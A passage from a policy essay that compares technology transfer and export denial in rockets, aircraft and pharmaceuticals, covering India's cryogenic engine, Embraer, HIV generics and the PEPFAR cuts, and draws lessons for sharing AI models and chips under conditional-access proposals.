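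Kalam later led the SLV-3 project, which put a satellite into orbit in 1980. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *India's Missiles* (1989) calls the rocket's design virtually identical to the Scout's. Both rockets were 23 metres long, had four solid-fuel stages and could lift 40 kilograms. They differed in some ways, including how they steered, and Indian engineers still had to learn how to build the SLV-3. West Germany's aerospace agency helped by testing a model of the first stage in its wind tunnel, training Indian scientists in the light, heat-resistant materials used in nozzles and nosecones, and, from 1976, teaching them rocket guidance.

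On May 22, 1989, India tested the Agni, a missile designed to carry a one-ton payload 1,500 miles. Its first stage came from the SLV-3. The evidence for this is good, because India had no other large booster and both stages carried nine tons of fuel. The article also argues that the Agni's guidance came from the German programme. That claim is weaker, because India had not described the guidance system and the argument depends on parallels between Indian and German work on similar processors.

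None of these suppliers had licensed a missile, but India combined their training, published reports and help with a civilian rocket to build one. Japan had comparable solid-fuel skills and a stronger industry but made a different choice, which suggests that the recipient's security concerns mattered more than the technology. India still feared nuclear-armed China, as it had before its own 1974 nuclear test, and no ally had promised to protect it with nuclear weapons.

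### The engine that Russia did not teach India to build

A cryogenic engine burns hydrogen and oxygen that have been cooled into liquids. It is very difficult to build, but it gets more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines, which helps a rocket carry heavy communications satellites to high orbits.

India had several chances to start work on a cryogenic engine earlier, according to a history in the Indian magazine Frontline. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) began work in 1971 but soon abandoned it. In the mid-1970s a French company offered to transfer its cryogenic technology for 10 million rupees. ISRO declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on another French engine, the Viking. It had obtained the Viking technology partly by sending about 35 engineers to France, where they did 100 person-years of work on the engine's development. When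 ISRO asked about the cryogenic engine again a decade later, France wanted 10 billion rupees and restrictions on commercial launches.

By then ISRO estimated that it would need about 15 years to develop an engine without foreign help and six with imported technology. India approached the United States and Japan without success. In January 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two cryogenic stages and the know-how to make more, for 2.35 billion rupees (about $128 million). The Soviet stage replaced an Indian one that the Indian government had approved two months earlier.

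The United States objected because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement among seven countries to limit the spread of rockets able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on both space agencies. In July 1993 Russia, which had inherited the contract, agreed to withhold the technology. It could still ship engines, which one American official thought might sell for only $2 million or $3 million each without the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993).

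In return, Washington gave Russia a $400 million contract for work on the International Space Station and permission to launch nine foreign satellites at close to Western prices. Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian space agency, told a parliamentary hearing that co-operation with the Americans would earn about $600 million, while the Indian contract, which he valued at $350 million, would create a competitor. India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993) reports his remarks as an admission of self-interest.

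Under the new terms, India paid the original price for four flight stages and two mock-ups, instead of two flight stages and the know-how. Russia charged $3 million each for three further stages. At that rate, the two flight stages added under the new terms were worth $6 million, so the know-how was probably most of the value of the 1991 deal.

ISRO then spent much of its money on the launcher and an engine of its own. FlightGlobal reported that the launcher took almost half of India's $330 million space budget in 1995/96. Six rockets flew with Russian stages from 2001, and only two succeeded. India's own engine failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded on January 5, 2014, more than 20 years after Russia withdrew.

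The refusal did not cause all of that delay. If ISRO had mastered the Russian technology in six years, as it hoped, it would have had an engine in 1997, 17 years earlier than it did. But ISRO underestimated how long it would take working alone by about five years, and its six-year estimate may have been optimistic too. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reports that Indian scientists said they had already received drawings of the engine. If so, the drawings saved them much less time than working with Russian engineers might have.

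The refusal seems to have done little to control missiles. Liquid hydrogen boils away unless kept at about −253°C, which makes it a poor fuel for a weapon that has to be ready at short notice, and no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). American officials worried more about related skills, such as joining rocket stages. But India already had the Agni missile, and in April 2012 it tested a solid-fuel version with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, almost two years before its cryogenic engine worked.

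Russia kept India out of the launch market only for a time. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to launch satellites for the British company OneWeb, and India launched 72 of them on a larger rocket with an Indian cryogenic engine. Suppliers now offer India better terms. In December 2025, Russia agreed to transfer all the technology for another advanced engine, the RD-191M, according to Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO* (2025).

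### Design in Brazil and assembly in Shanghai

Embraer built foreign aircraft under licence, but it began with a Brazilian design. Engineers at an air force research centre in Brazil designed the Bandeirante, a small passenger aircraft that first flew in 1968, and the government founded Embraer the next year to manufacture it. The company then built an Italian jet trainer under licence and, from 1974, light aircraft designed by the American company Piper. Cessna, which sold more aircraft in Brazil, had refused Embraer's terms. Embraer learned how to run a factory from this licensed production, while its engineers went on designing aircraft.

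The state gave Embraer customers and money. The air force placed large early orders, the government raised import duties on competing light aircraft, and Brazilian companies could put 1% of the income tax they owed into Embraer shares. Embraer also had to sell abroad, because the Brazilian market was too small to support it. By 1982 Fairchild, an American manufacturer, was complaining to US trade authorities about Embraer's subsidised Bandeirante aircraft.

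The government privatised Embraer in 1994, when the company was losing a lot of money. Its next aircraft, a 50-seat jet, was a great success, and Embraer became the third-largest maker of airliners after Airbus and Boeing. Its main competitor in regional jets, Canada's Bombardier, sold its last airliner business in 2020. Canada had also profited from Embraer's rise, because a Canadian company supplied the Bandeirante's engines, but it lost an industry to Embraer.

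China began by assembling American airliners. Under a 1985 agreement with McDonnell Douglas, workers in Shanghai put together 35 of them, mostly from American parts. A second agreement, for a newer model with many more Chinese parts, produced two aircraft before it ended. The workers learned to build to American standards, but McDonnell Douglas had already designed the wing and structure and decided how the systems fitted together. In the mid-1990s American officials learned that some of the machine tools the company had sold for the airliner project had gone instead to a Chinese factory that did military work.

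Making even very advanced parts may not teach a company to produce a whole airliner. Japanese companies, including Mitsubishi, make about 35% of the structure of Boeing's 787. But Mitsubishi gave up its own regional jet in 2023 after 15 years, largely because it could not get the aircraft certified as safe. Certification requires a company to prove how every system behaves when something fails, and Boeing had always done that for the aircraft Mitsubishi made parts for.

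A protected home market helped both Embraer and China's state-owned manufacturer COMAC, because early customers were willing to wait and to put up with faults. Japan's satellite makers had less protection after 1990, when Japan, under threat of trade sanctions, agreed to let foreign companies compete for most of its government's non-research satellites. American companies won most of the orders. Protection works best when the company eventually has to please customers who can buy elsewhere, as Embraer had to within ten years. COMAC's C919 went into service in 2023 with approval only from China's regulator, so Chinese airlines were almost its only possible customers.

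### Engines that a government can withhold

COMAC designed the C919 itself but bought its engines from CFM International, a joint venture between America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. Few companies can make an airliner engine that is efficient and reliable enough. The turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and manufacturers use millions of hours of airline service to learn which parts wear out. Western military engines also benefit from a large civilian supply chain, whereas China "hardly has a civil engine industry", according to The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam*.

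In late May 2025 the United States suspended licences for exports to COMAC, including engines, in retaliation for Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in many magnets and weapons. After negotiations, Washington let GE resume deliveries in early July. The halt of about five weeks did little lasting harm, but a permanent one would have stopped production of the C919 once COMAC had used up its stock of engines. France could not have supplied the engines alone, because GE makes the hottest and most difficult section.

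Control of the engines gave the United States leverage to win concessions on rare earths. China had leverage too, because American manufacturers could not quickly replace its rare earths. A poorer country with an aircraft industry but nothing comparable to withhold would have been in a much weaker position.

Embraer has always bought its engines abroad and has let several companies compete to supply them. This protects it against a supplier that raises prices or goes bankrupt. It protects Embraer less against the American government, because nearly all of these engines fall under American export rules in some way. In 2006 the United States stopped Embraer from selling Brazilian-designed military aircraft to Venezuela because they contained American technology.

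China has spent more than a decade developing the CJ-1000A to replace the C919's imported engine. The suspension strengthened the case for funding that work, which was already under way. Brazil has never seriously tried to build an airliner engine. It has less money to develop one, and doing so would cost much more than an occasional lost sale.

### Why complex weapons have become harder to copy

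Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, offer a general explanation for these difficulties. Many scholars assume that a country that is behind can catch up cheaply by copying, since it avoids the leader's research costs and mistakes. Gilli and Gilli argue that copying is an advantage only if two conditions hold:

1. The imitator can easily acquire the laboratories, factories and skills that it needs to use foreign designs.
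2. The innovator's knowledge spreads quickly, before the weapon becomes obsolete.

They think both conditions held a century ago but that complexity has since undermined them. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three hundred components can form about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 can form 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has also grown, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

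Much of what engineers learn in this work is tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and cannot fully write down. Thousands of employees each hold a small part of it, so a single spy or defector cannot take it all. Even the innovator can lose it. When the United States tried to resume making a nuclear warhead material after about two decades, few records survived and most of the experts had left. Succeeding took ten years and more than $90 million.

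Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two cases. In 1906 Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade and had neglected several of the technologies involved, yet it matched the British ships within three to five years. China started work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s, aiming to match America's F-22. Chinese hackers stole about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also got engineering help from Russia, Israel and others, and spent $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. The J-20 entered service in 2017 with weaker engines than its designers had planned, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 in several ways.

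The J-20's engine problem has since eased. According to 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines*, J-20s with the Chinese WS-15 engine began to enter service in 2026. The engine is nominally more powerful than the F-22's, but its reliability is unproven. China also revealed two new combat aircraft at the end of 2024. The Strategist's *Something old, something new* (2025) argues that these aircraft should end the idea that China's industry merely copies the West. Erickson (2024) quotes the Pentagon's view that China's air force is "rapidly approaching technology typical of U.S. standards".

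Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China could not catch up cheaply and fast, so these developments do not refute their argument. China took about 50 years to get this far after its first purchases of British engine technology, which CSIS's *Powering Proliferation* dates to the 1970s. The comparison with the F-22 is less damaging to China than it looks, however, because the American aircraft also took about 20 years to develop and the United States started with far more experience. Gilli and Gilli put the cost advantage from copying at only 14–20%, but their own estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22 imply 16–30%.

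A state may also gain a lot from copying even if its weapons don't match the best. India's Agni missile changed what India could threaten without having to equal an American missile. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from MITRE, an American research organisation that works for the government, attributes most of China's current military capability to technology China absorbed from elsewhere.

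### What refusing and sharing achieved

| | What the supplier did | Delay | Rival | Supplier's influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's rockets | Shared know-how up to the 1969 level, then sold hardware only | About 20 years from the 1973 decision to an all-Japanese rocket | A capable launcher that won few foreign customers | The United States lost its veto over launches for others |
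| India's cryogenic engine | Persuaded Russia to withhold know-how | Perhaps 10 to 17 years | A launcher that sells flights abroad | Little control over Indian launches |
| Brazil's aircraft | Licensed designs and sold engines | None intended | A leading exporter of airliners | Strong, through engines and other parts |
| China's C919 | Sold engines, with a halt of about five weeks in 2025 | Little so far | An airliner that sells mainly at home | Strong until China has a good engine of its own |

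Suppliers kept their influence longest when they sold finished components. Embraer has relied on foreign engines for more than half a century, and in that time it has taken customers from American and Canadian companies. Refusing to share know-how delayed Japan and India, but once each country had its own technology, the United States no longer had the control that comes with being the supplier.

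Four cases cannot settle which policy is better, especially since suppliers chose their policies according to the buyer. The United States was strictest where it feared missiles, and governments with military worries are also the most determined to build their own technology. Brazil might have stayed with foreign engines under almost any American policy. Still, a supplier seems to keep its influence longer if it rarely uses that influence, because a buyer that does not expect a cut-off has little reason to pay for a substitute.

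Refusal also worked only if other suppliers refused. The United States could not stop Russia's contract with India by withholding its own engine, so it had to pay Russia, which was desperate for money in 1993. Persuading China to stop publishing strong AI models would cost much more, if China agreed at all.

### How far AI resembles aerospace

Training a frontier model requires the kind of tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli describe, which engineers gain mainly by training models themselves. Using a hosted model teaches them little about training one, just as assembling airliners in Shanghai taught workers little about designing a wing. A country that wants to compete in AI would do better to copy Embraer and let its engineers design something modest early, even if foreign models are better. A government can help by being the first customer, as Brazil's air force was. Brazil's import duties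 would be harder to copy, since most people reach foreign AI services over the internet.

Advanced chips resemble jet engines, because the skill of making them took decades to build up and the American government can stop their export. Chips are easier to smuggle, though, because a data centre can use them without anyone certifying them. An airline cannot use a stolen engine for long, because it needs the manufacturer's spare parts and regulators check the maintenance records.

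A finished AI model is easier to copy than an aircraft. The hackers who stole data on American stealth fighters gave China drawings, but China still had to learn how to build the aircraft. Someone who copies a model's weights has the working product and can run it the same day on suitable chips. The weights already contain the results of the developers' trial and error, so the person running the model doesn't need to understand them. Tacit knowledge therefore protects a leading company's next model much better than its current one.

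Withholding technology may also help a supplier less in AI than in aerospace. A rocket design can stay useful for 30 years, so holding a rival back for ten may be a major advantage. Withholding an AI model holds a rival back only until someone publishes an equally good one, which may take less than a year.

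## Pharmaceuticals: generic drugs, vaccine licences and aid withdrawal

Medicines raise few of the military fears that shaped policy on reactors and rockets. When India learned to make modern drugs, it threatened Western companies' profits but hardly anyone's security, so its rise shows the effects of commercial rivalry alone.

### Permission and know-how

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make and sell an invention, usually for 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. A patent licence is permission to use the invention during that time. Technology transfer goes further than a licence. The Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed organisation that negotiates licences for poorer countries, defines it as moving the knowledge, skills and processes needed to make a product from one organisation or site to another.

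A company needs only permission to copy most tablets, since a good chemist can identify the molecule, find a way to make it and show that the copy works like the original. Vaccines are harder to copy because they contain large or fragile biological materials that small changes in temperature or mixing can spoil. A company with a licence to make a vaccine but no help from its inventor may need years to get the process right.

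### India's generic drug industry

In the early 1950s foreign companies dominated India's drug market, so the government built its own factories. UNICEF and the World Health Organization (WHO) helped it set up a penicillin plant near Pune in 1954, and in the 1960s the Soviet Union helped it build plants for antibiotics and synthetic drugs. The state companies later lost a lot of money, but they trained people who went on to work for private companies. Kallam Anji Reddy worked at the Soviet-aided company in Hyderabad before he founded Dr. Reddy's Laboratories, now one of India's largest drug makers.

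India's Patents Act of 1970 then abolished patents on medicines themselves and allowed patents only on the process of making them, for seven years at most. An Indian company could therefore sell a new Swiss drug at home as soon as it found a different way to make it. Foreign companies' share of the Indian market fell from about two-thirds in 1970 to less than a quarter by the mid-2000s. Other poor countries with equally weak patent laws but few chemists gained much less, as absorptive capacity would predict.

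India's generic drug industry became important to the rest of the world because of HIV. In 2000 a year's supply of the three-drug antiretroviral combination that controls the virus cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered it to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 and to governments for $600. Five Western companies had announced discounts in May 2000, but according to *Driving a decade of change*, a history of patents and HIV treatment, their prices were still far above those of generic producers. Indian companies also combined several drugs in one pill.

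Most of the customers were other poor countries. In *HIV/AIDS Drugs for Sub-Saharan Africa*, Chien (2007) studied 2,162 orders from 2004 to early 2006. Generic companies supplied 63% of the drugs, on average at about a third of the brand companies' prices. India made 85% of these generics. The rest came from South Africa, mostly from one company licensed by the brand companies.

Prices continued to fall as the market grew. *Affordability of adult HIV/AIDS treatment in developing countries* reports that the average price of a year's treatment fell from $464 in 2003 to $137 in 2015, while total spending rose from $63 million to $1.53 billion, which implies that buyers got about 80 times as much treatment. Indian companies supplied more than 94% of the generic treatments. They expanded so quickly partly because they had large, reliable customers, including the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis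 and Malaria and the American programme PEPFAR, which both began in the early 2000s.

#### How the established companies responded

Western governments used trade rules to limit what Indian drug companies could sell. They never tried to stop Indians from learning to make drugs, though the United States did try this with rocket engines. In 1992 the United States withdrew duty-free treatment from about $60 million of Indian exports, mainly drugs and chemicals, because of India's patent law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, took effect in 1995 and required India to grant patents on medicines themselves from 2005.

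For newer drugs, the patent owner can therefore decide again which countries get cheap copies. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months, has a list price of about $28,000 a year in the United States. Its maker, Gilead, has licensed six companies to sell generic versions in 120 countries, and UNAIDS expects these to cost $40 a year from 2027 (*Ending AIDS starts with access*, 2026). Brazil took part in the drug's trials but did not get a licence (UNAIDS, *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms*, 2026). Its government is considering a compulsory licence, which would let someone else make the drug without Gilead's consent. Brazil can threaten this because it has its own drug industry.

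India competes mostly at the cheap end of the market. Harjivan (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, put its share of the world's generic medicines at about 20% by volume. It accounts for less than 4% of global pharmaceutical exports by value, according to The Wire's *NITI's Warning on Pharma Import Dependence Meets CII's Case for Chinese Technology*. The companies that invented the HIV drugs had never sold much in Africa, so they lost little there. They had more to fear from patients in rich countries seeing how little the pills cost to make.

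### Chinese ingredients in Indian pills

India is a successful drug exporter but still depends on foreign suppliers. A tablet consists of filler and an active ingredient, which treats the disease. India is very good at turning active ingredients into tablets, but it buys many of the ingredients, and the chemicals for making them, from China.

China's share of India's bulk drug imports rose from 59% in the financial year ending in March 2014 to 74% in the year ending in March 2025, when India bought $3.4 billion worth from China, according to *Bulk Drug Imports from China vis-à-vis India's total bulk drug imports* (Abrol, 2026). The share was still about 73% in the first half of the next financial year, according to the Pharmaceutical Ingredients Review (2025).

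These are shares of imports, and India also makes many ingredients itself. Harjivan assumes that India makes half of the ingredients it uses and estimates that China supplies about a third of the total. For some drugs, however, there is hardly any alternative to China. Madhyamam's *India still imports over 70% of key pharma ingredients from China* reports that China supplied nearly 96% of India's imports of 6-APA, the starting material for many penicillins, and nearly 98% of its imports of the antibiotic erythromycin.

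India used to make much more of its own penicillin, but its factories stopped production when Chinese ones undercut them, and the country lost the skills and equipment. A fermentation plant takes years to build, so a sudden Chinese export ban would do damage far out of proportion to the size of the trade. India exports about $30 billion of medicines each year and could not make many of them without a few million dollars' worth of a particular Chinese chemical.

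The Indian government now subsidises domestic production of 41 critical ingredients, and companies have taken up the subsidies for 33 of them. An Indian company restarted large-scale penicillin production in 2024 with this support, but China's share of India's imports of penicillin and its salts still rose from 77% to about 93% the following year. Even with subsidised factories at home, drug makers will keep buying from China as long as its ingredients are cheaper. The Wire reports that Indian industry has meanwhile asked for more Chinese technology and capital.

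### The Serum Institute and the 2021 export halt

The Serum Institute of India, a private company in Pune, was the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses before the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2020 the British-Swedish company AstraZeneca licensed it to produce a billion doses of the vaccine that Oxford University had designed, for India and other low- and middle-income countries. AstraZeneca and Oxford also shared the manufacturing process. Because the Serum Institute already had the factories and the staff, it was selling the vaccine by January 2021.

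COVAX, the international scheme to supply poorer countries, relied heavily on doses from the Serum Institute of India. In late March 2021, as infections rose rapidly in India, the government halted most vaccine exports. UNICEF, which handled deliveries, expected COVAX to be 190 million doses short by the end of June. The Serum Institute did not resume shipments to COVAX until late November. Some African countries could not get second doses on time for people who had already received their first.

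India had received the technology, but it could now cut off countries outside the agreement with AstraZeneca. The licence did not protect those countries, because the Indian government controlled exports from the factory. India's decision was understandable when hospitals in Delhi were running out of oxygen, and rich countries had also put themselves first. The Serum Institute was itself exposed to decisions by foreign governments. In April its chief executive publicly asked President Biden to release American filters and other supplies it needed.

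A regional supplier can therefore reduce its neighbours' dependence on rich countries while making them dependent on itself. Much of the world now relies on India for routine vaccines too. India supplies about 60% of the vaccines UNICEF buys, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau.

### The mRNA programme in South Africa

In 2021 the WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool set up a programme to spread the ability to make mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for producing a harmless piece of a virus. Moderna made one of the two leading mRNA vaccines, and Pfizer and BioNTech together made the other.

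Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but neither Moderna nor Pfizer and BioNTech would teach the programme how to make their vaccines. The South African company Afrigen copied the composition of Moderna's vaccine from public information and designed the manufacturing process and tests itself. It made its first laboratory batches early in 2022.

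Afrigen was then supposed to pass its process on to partners in 15 countries, including Brazil, Senegal and Indonesia. It provides documents, training and practical demonstrations. WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme* dates the first completed transfer to September 2024, when the South African vaccine maker Biovac received the technology.

Medicines Patent Pool's *From vision to reality*, written around the end of 2024, expected the programme's remaining partners to receive the technology in 2025 and all of them to have demonstrated it by December 2026. The Medicines Patent Pool (2025) announced in June 2025 that the programme had enabled all 15 partners to receive "foundational mRNA technology". But by October 2026 the programme had completed only four transfer demonstrations, with three more planned by the end of the year. Even if it keeps to that plan, fewer than half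 of the partners will have demonstrated the technology on time.

Afrigen's vaccine worked in mice, hamsters and monkeys, but the programme stopped developing it before any trials in people, by which time there was little demand for another COVID-19 vaccine. After five years the programme has no vaccine to sell, though it has given South Africa real skills. Afrigen's site met the international standard for manufacturing medicines in May 2026, and partners are doing early research on vaccines for tuberculosis, HIV and other diseases.

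The programme is seeking €25 million in aid for coordination during its next stage, from 2027 to 2030, but has not secured the full amount. Trials of any vaccine would need separate funding.

#### A factory without orders

The Medicines Patent Pool warns that new factories may stand idle unless they have products, trained staff, capable regulators and customers. This had already happened in South Africa. In March 2022 the drug company Aspen obtained a licence to sell Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in Africa under its own brand. Aspen had a modern factory that had already been filling vials with the vaccine, but it received no orders.

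African governments had said for years that they wanted African vaccines. But international agencies buy many of the continent's vaccines, usually from large Indian producers that can charge less, and by 2022 donors were giving COVID-19 doses away. Gavi, the alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, has since offered African manufacturers up to $1.2 billion over ten years. It pays them when a vaccine gets WHO approval and again when they win an order, which should help cover a new producer's higher costs. The Indian makers of HIV drugs had a much easier start, with a huge home market and donors who bought in bulk.

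### The American aid cuts of 2025

On January 24, 2025, the US government ordered most organisations it funded abroad to stop work. The order covered PEPFAR, which supported HIV services in 55 countries. Waivers soon allowed some treatment to resume, but the government cancelled many projects and closed USAID, the agency that ran much of the programme.

*The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) compares PEPFAR's records from more than 31,000 clinics and community sites before and after the freeze.

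| PEPFAR-supported service | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| People on HIV treatment | −1% |
| HIV tests | −18% |
| People starting treatment | −24% |
| People starting preventive drugs | −33% |
| Health workers who deliver services | −24% (about 62,500 people) |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks because clinics found fewer new HIV cases, and untested people cannot start treatment. People who already knew they had HIV mostly kept getting their pills. The records also don't show whether a clinic treated nobody or failed to report. Clinics that dropped out of the data had been treating about 442,000 people, and the records don't show what happened to them.

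The quarterly figures show more disruption. The Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs* found that the reported number of people on treatment fell in 31 of 53 countries after the freeze. It fell by more than half in Lesotho and by more than 100,000 in both Zambia and Mozambique before recovering. South Africa accounted for 2.9 million of the 3.7 million total fall, but part of this was a change in reporting. AVAC's *New analysis shows decline in PEPFAR-supported HIV treatment* explains that PEPFAR reclassified some of its support, so a patient could disappear from its count without losing treatment.

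Forecasts of deaths varied widely because they made different assumptions about what would happen next. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning* estimated that a complete and permanent end to American HIV funding could cause 4.1 million additional deaths by 2030 (range 1.6 million to 6.6 million), more than half of them in Mozambique, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, which expected smaller cuts, suggested 30,000 additional deaths over five years. For Zimbabwe, *The impact of US Government Stop Work Order on HIV epidemic trajectory* estimated that a 90-day pause alone would cause 6,000 more HIV infections in 2025. The highest estimates assumed that funding would stop completely, which has not happened. Deaths from missed prevention will take years to appear.

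#### What governments did next

How well a country coped with the aid cuts depended largely on what it was already paying for. South Africa's government financed 86% of the country's HIV treatment, while PEPFAR covered half of the spending on prevention, according to *U.S. Funding Cuts and Health System Challenges in Community-Based HIV Programmes*. The country could therefore keep buying HIV drugs, but it lost more than 8,000 American-funded health workers, according to Luke and Konah's *Impact of PEPFAR Funding Cuts on HIV Programme Performance and Outcomes* (2026). In July 2025 its treasury released about 750 million rand ($42 million) for health services and research affected by the cuts.

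Nigeria and Mozambique were much more exposed. Foreign donors provide up to 98% of HIV funding in Nigeria and 94% in Mozambique, according to Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026). Nigeria's parliament added about $200 million to the health budget within weeks of the freeze. Mozambique had less room to respond because its public debt is almost as large as its annual economic output.

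The United States then began to replace its old programmes with five-year agreements under which it pays less each year and the recipient pays more. By November 19, 2026, 36 countries had signed, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*. The 35 agreements with published totals are worth at least $26.7 billion, of which recipients are to provide about 40%. Nigeria promised 59% of its package and Botswana 78%, while Mozambique and Malawi each promised less than a quarter. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, examined 18 agreements and calculates that US funding will fall by 43% to 97% by the final year, with the largest cut in Rwanda.

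### Self-reliance or loss

Governments started paying more, but not nearly enough to make up for the cuts. International funding for HIV fell from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $7.3 billion in 2025, according to UNAIDS. HEJNU's *Global HIV funding suffers biggest annual drop in two decades* reports that domestic spending rose by 4% and reached nearly 60% of the total. These figures imply that governments added roughly $0.4 billion, a little over a quarter of what donors had withdrawn.

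They mostly protected treatment, because patients who stop taking their pills soon fall ill. Fewer people defended prevention. Over 80% of the community organisations in one survey were working at less than half their capacity by the end of 2025, according to Global Issues. This loss may prove expensive, because everyone who becomes infected will need treatment for life.

The new agreements may make countries more self-reliant over five years, but partly because their HIV programmes may become small enough for them to fund alone. Think Global Health found eleven countries where combined American and domestic health spending would fall by an average of nearly 19% by 2030, even if the governments paid everything they had promised.

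The withdrawal of aid also did not change where drugs are made. If Mozambique's health ministry pays for its own HIV drugs, it still buys them from India, which may make them from Chinese ingredients. But India's rise as a drug maker has made them far easier for Mozambique to afford. About 2.1 million Mozambicans were on treatment when the freeze began, according to *The impact of the U.S. funding interruption on HIV services* (Moiana Uetela, Tiberi and colleagues, 2025). At the recent price of less than $45 per person a year, their drugs cost under $95 million a year. At the brand price in 2000, $10,000 per person, they would have cost $21 billion, roughly the size of Mozambique's economy. India, the rival that Western drug companies tried to restrain, therefore did more to reduce Mozambique's dependence than the sudden loss of aid did.

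South Africa had gradually taken over most of the cost of treatment while American money was still arriving. One year is too short to judge what the other countries will manage, but the evidence so far favours a slow handover with dates and budgets over a sudden withdrawal.

### The duty to encourage technology transfer

Rich countries also have a legal duty to help the poorest ones learn. When developing countries agreed to protect patents under TRIPS, they expected technology in return. Article 66.2 requires developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, a UN-defined group that now has more than 40 members. The aim is to help these countries create "a sound and viable technological base". Governments do not have to transfer technology themselves, and private companies own most of it.

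Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, read every report that developed countries had submitted about this duty from 1999 to 2007. She checked each of the 292 programmes they listed against two tests:

1. Does it specifically target least developed countries that belong to the World Trade Organization? Only 90 programmes did.
2. Does it encourage a transfer of technology? Of those 90, 64 did.

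Only 22% of the reported programmes therefore passed both tests, although Moon counted almost anything technical, including scholarships and support for schools. Australia listed about $300 million of help with governance. Ireland reported that it took no part in technology transfer, but argued that its aid for basic needs helped countries benefit from transfers made by others. No country reported every year, and only Sweden linked a particular programme to Article 66.2.

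Moon's results suggest that governments mostly relabelled aid they were already giving. They do not show that little technology reached anyone, because she did not measure how much did. Her follow-up study, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (Moon, 2011), again found little evidence of significant extra incentives. *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology* (Watal and Caminero, 2017), a World Trade Organization staff paper, found that members still disagreed about what "transfer of technology" and "incentives" meant.

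In 2018 the least developed countries asked for a rule that rich countries should report only incentives for technology transfers to them. TRIPS also provides for a general review of how the agreement works, but its members have never carried one out, according to *Towards a Development Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (2026).

A different concession has probably been worth more. TRIPS members have excused the least developed countries from granting patents on medicines until 2033. Bangladesh, which already had capable drug companies, used this freedom to make generic versions of drugs still under patent elsewhere, without needing any rich country to keep a promise.

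### Pledges and purchases in AI

Most current promises to share AI are at least as vague as Article 66.2. A supplier could report chatbot subscriptions or a sales seminar as "capacity building" without breaking its word. Moon's tests would be easy to adapt. A pledge could name the recipients, state what they should be able to do afterwards and exclude anything the supplier was already selling. Two years later, someone other than the supplier could check how many of the trained engineers were running or adapting models without its help. The mRNA programme shows why it matters what is counted, because 15 partners had "received" the technology when only a few had demonstrated it.

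A regional AI data centre would need steady customers as much as Aspen's factory did, because most of its costs are fixed. In an invented example, a centre with 1,000 chips costs $10 million a year to run, including replacing the chips. Each chip-hour costs about $1.43 if customers use the centre 80% of the time, but about $5.71 if they use it 20% of the time, in which case local companies will rent from an American cloud for less. Governments that want such a centre could commit their universities and ministries to buying time on it before anyone orders the chips.

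India restricted vaccine exports in 2021, and Kenya's government could similarly reserve a shared computing centre in Nairobi for Kenyans in an emergency, even if the centre normally served all of East Africa. Access to open-weight models is easier to protect, because every country can keep its own copy, while a vaccine dose that stays in India is one fewer for Ghana. Computing time is scarce, as vaccine doses are, so an agreement on a shared centre should settle in advance how much each country gets in a crisis.

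## Offering access in return for safety commitments

Suppliers have often asked for promises in return for technology. Japan agreed to use American rocket designs only for peaceful purposes, and the UAE gave up uranium enrichment to get a nuclear agreement with the United States. Several researchers have proposed similar bargains for AI, known as conditional access. A country would get models, chips or money in exchange for following rules meant to prevent misuse and accidents.

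### The main proposals

The best-known proposal is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. It suggests that the United States and its democratic allies found a group whose members commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits (especially with members in the Global South), and keeping dangerous systems from non-members. The benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and chip controls would stop outsiders from undercutting members that comply. A central organisation would write standards, and each government would apply them at home. A government that broke the standards would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and models.

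O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the package from the start. They could choose from subsidised access to models, help adapting them, computing power reserved for running them, training and cash.

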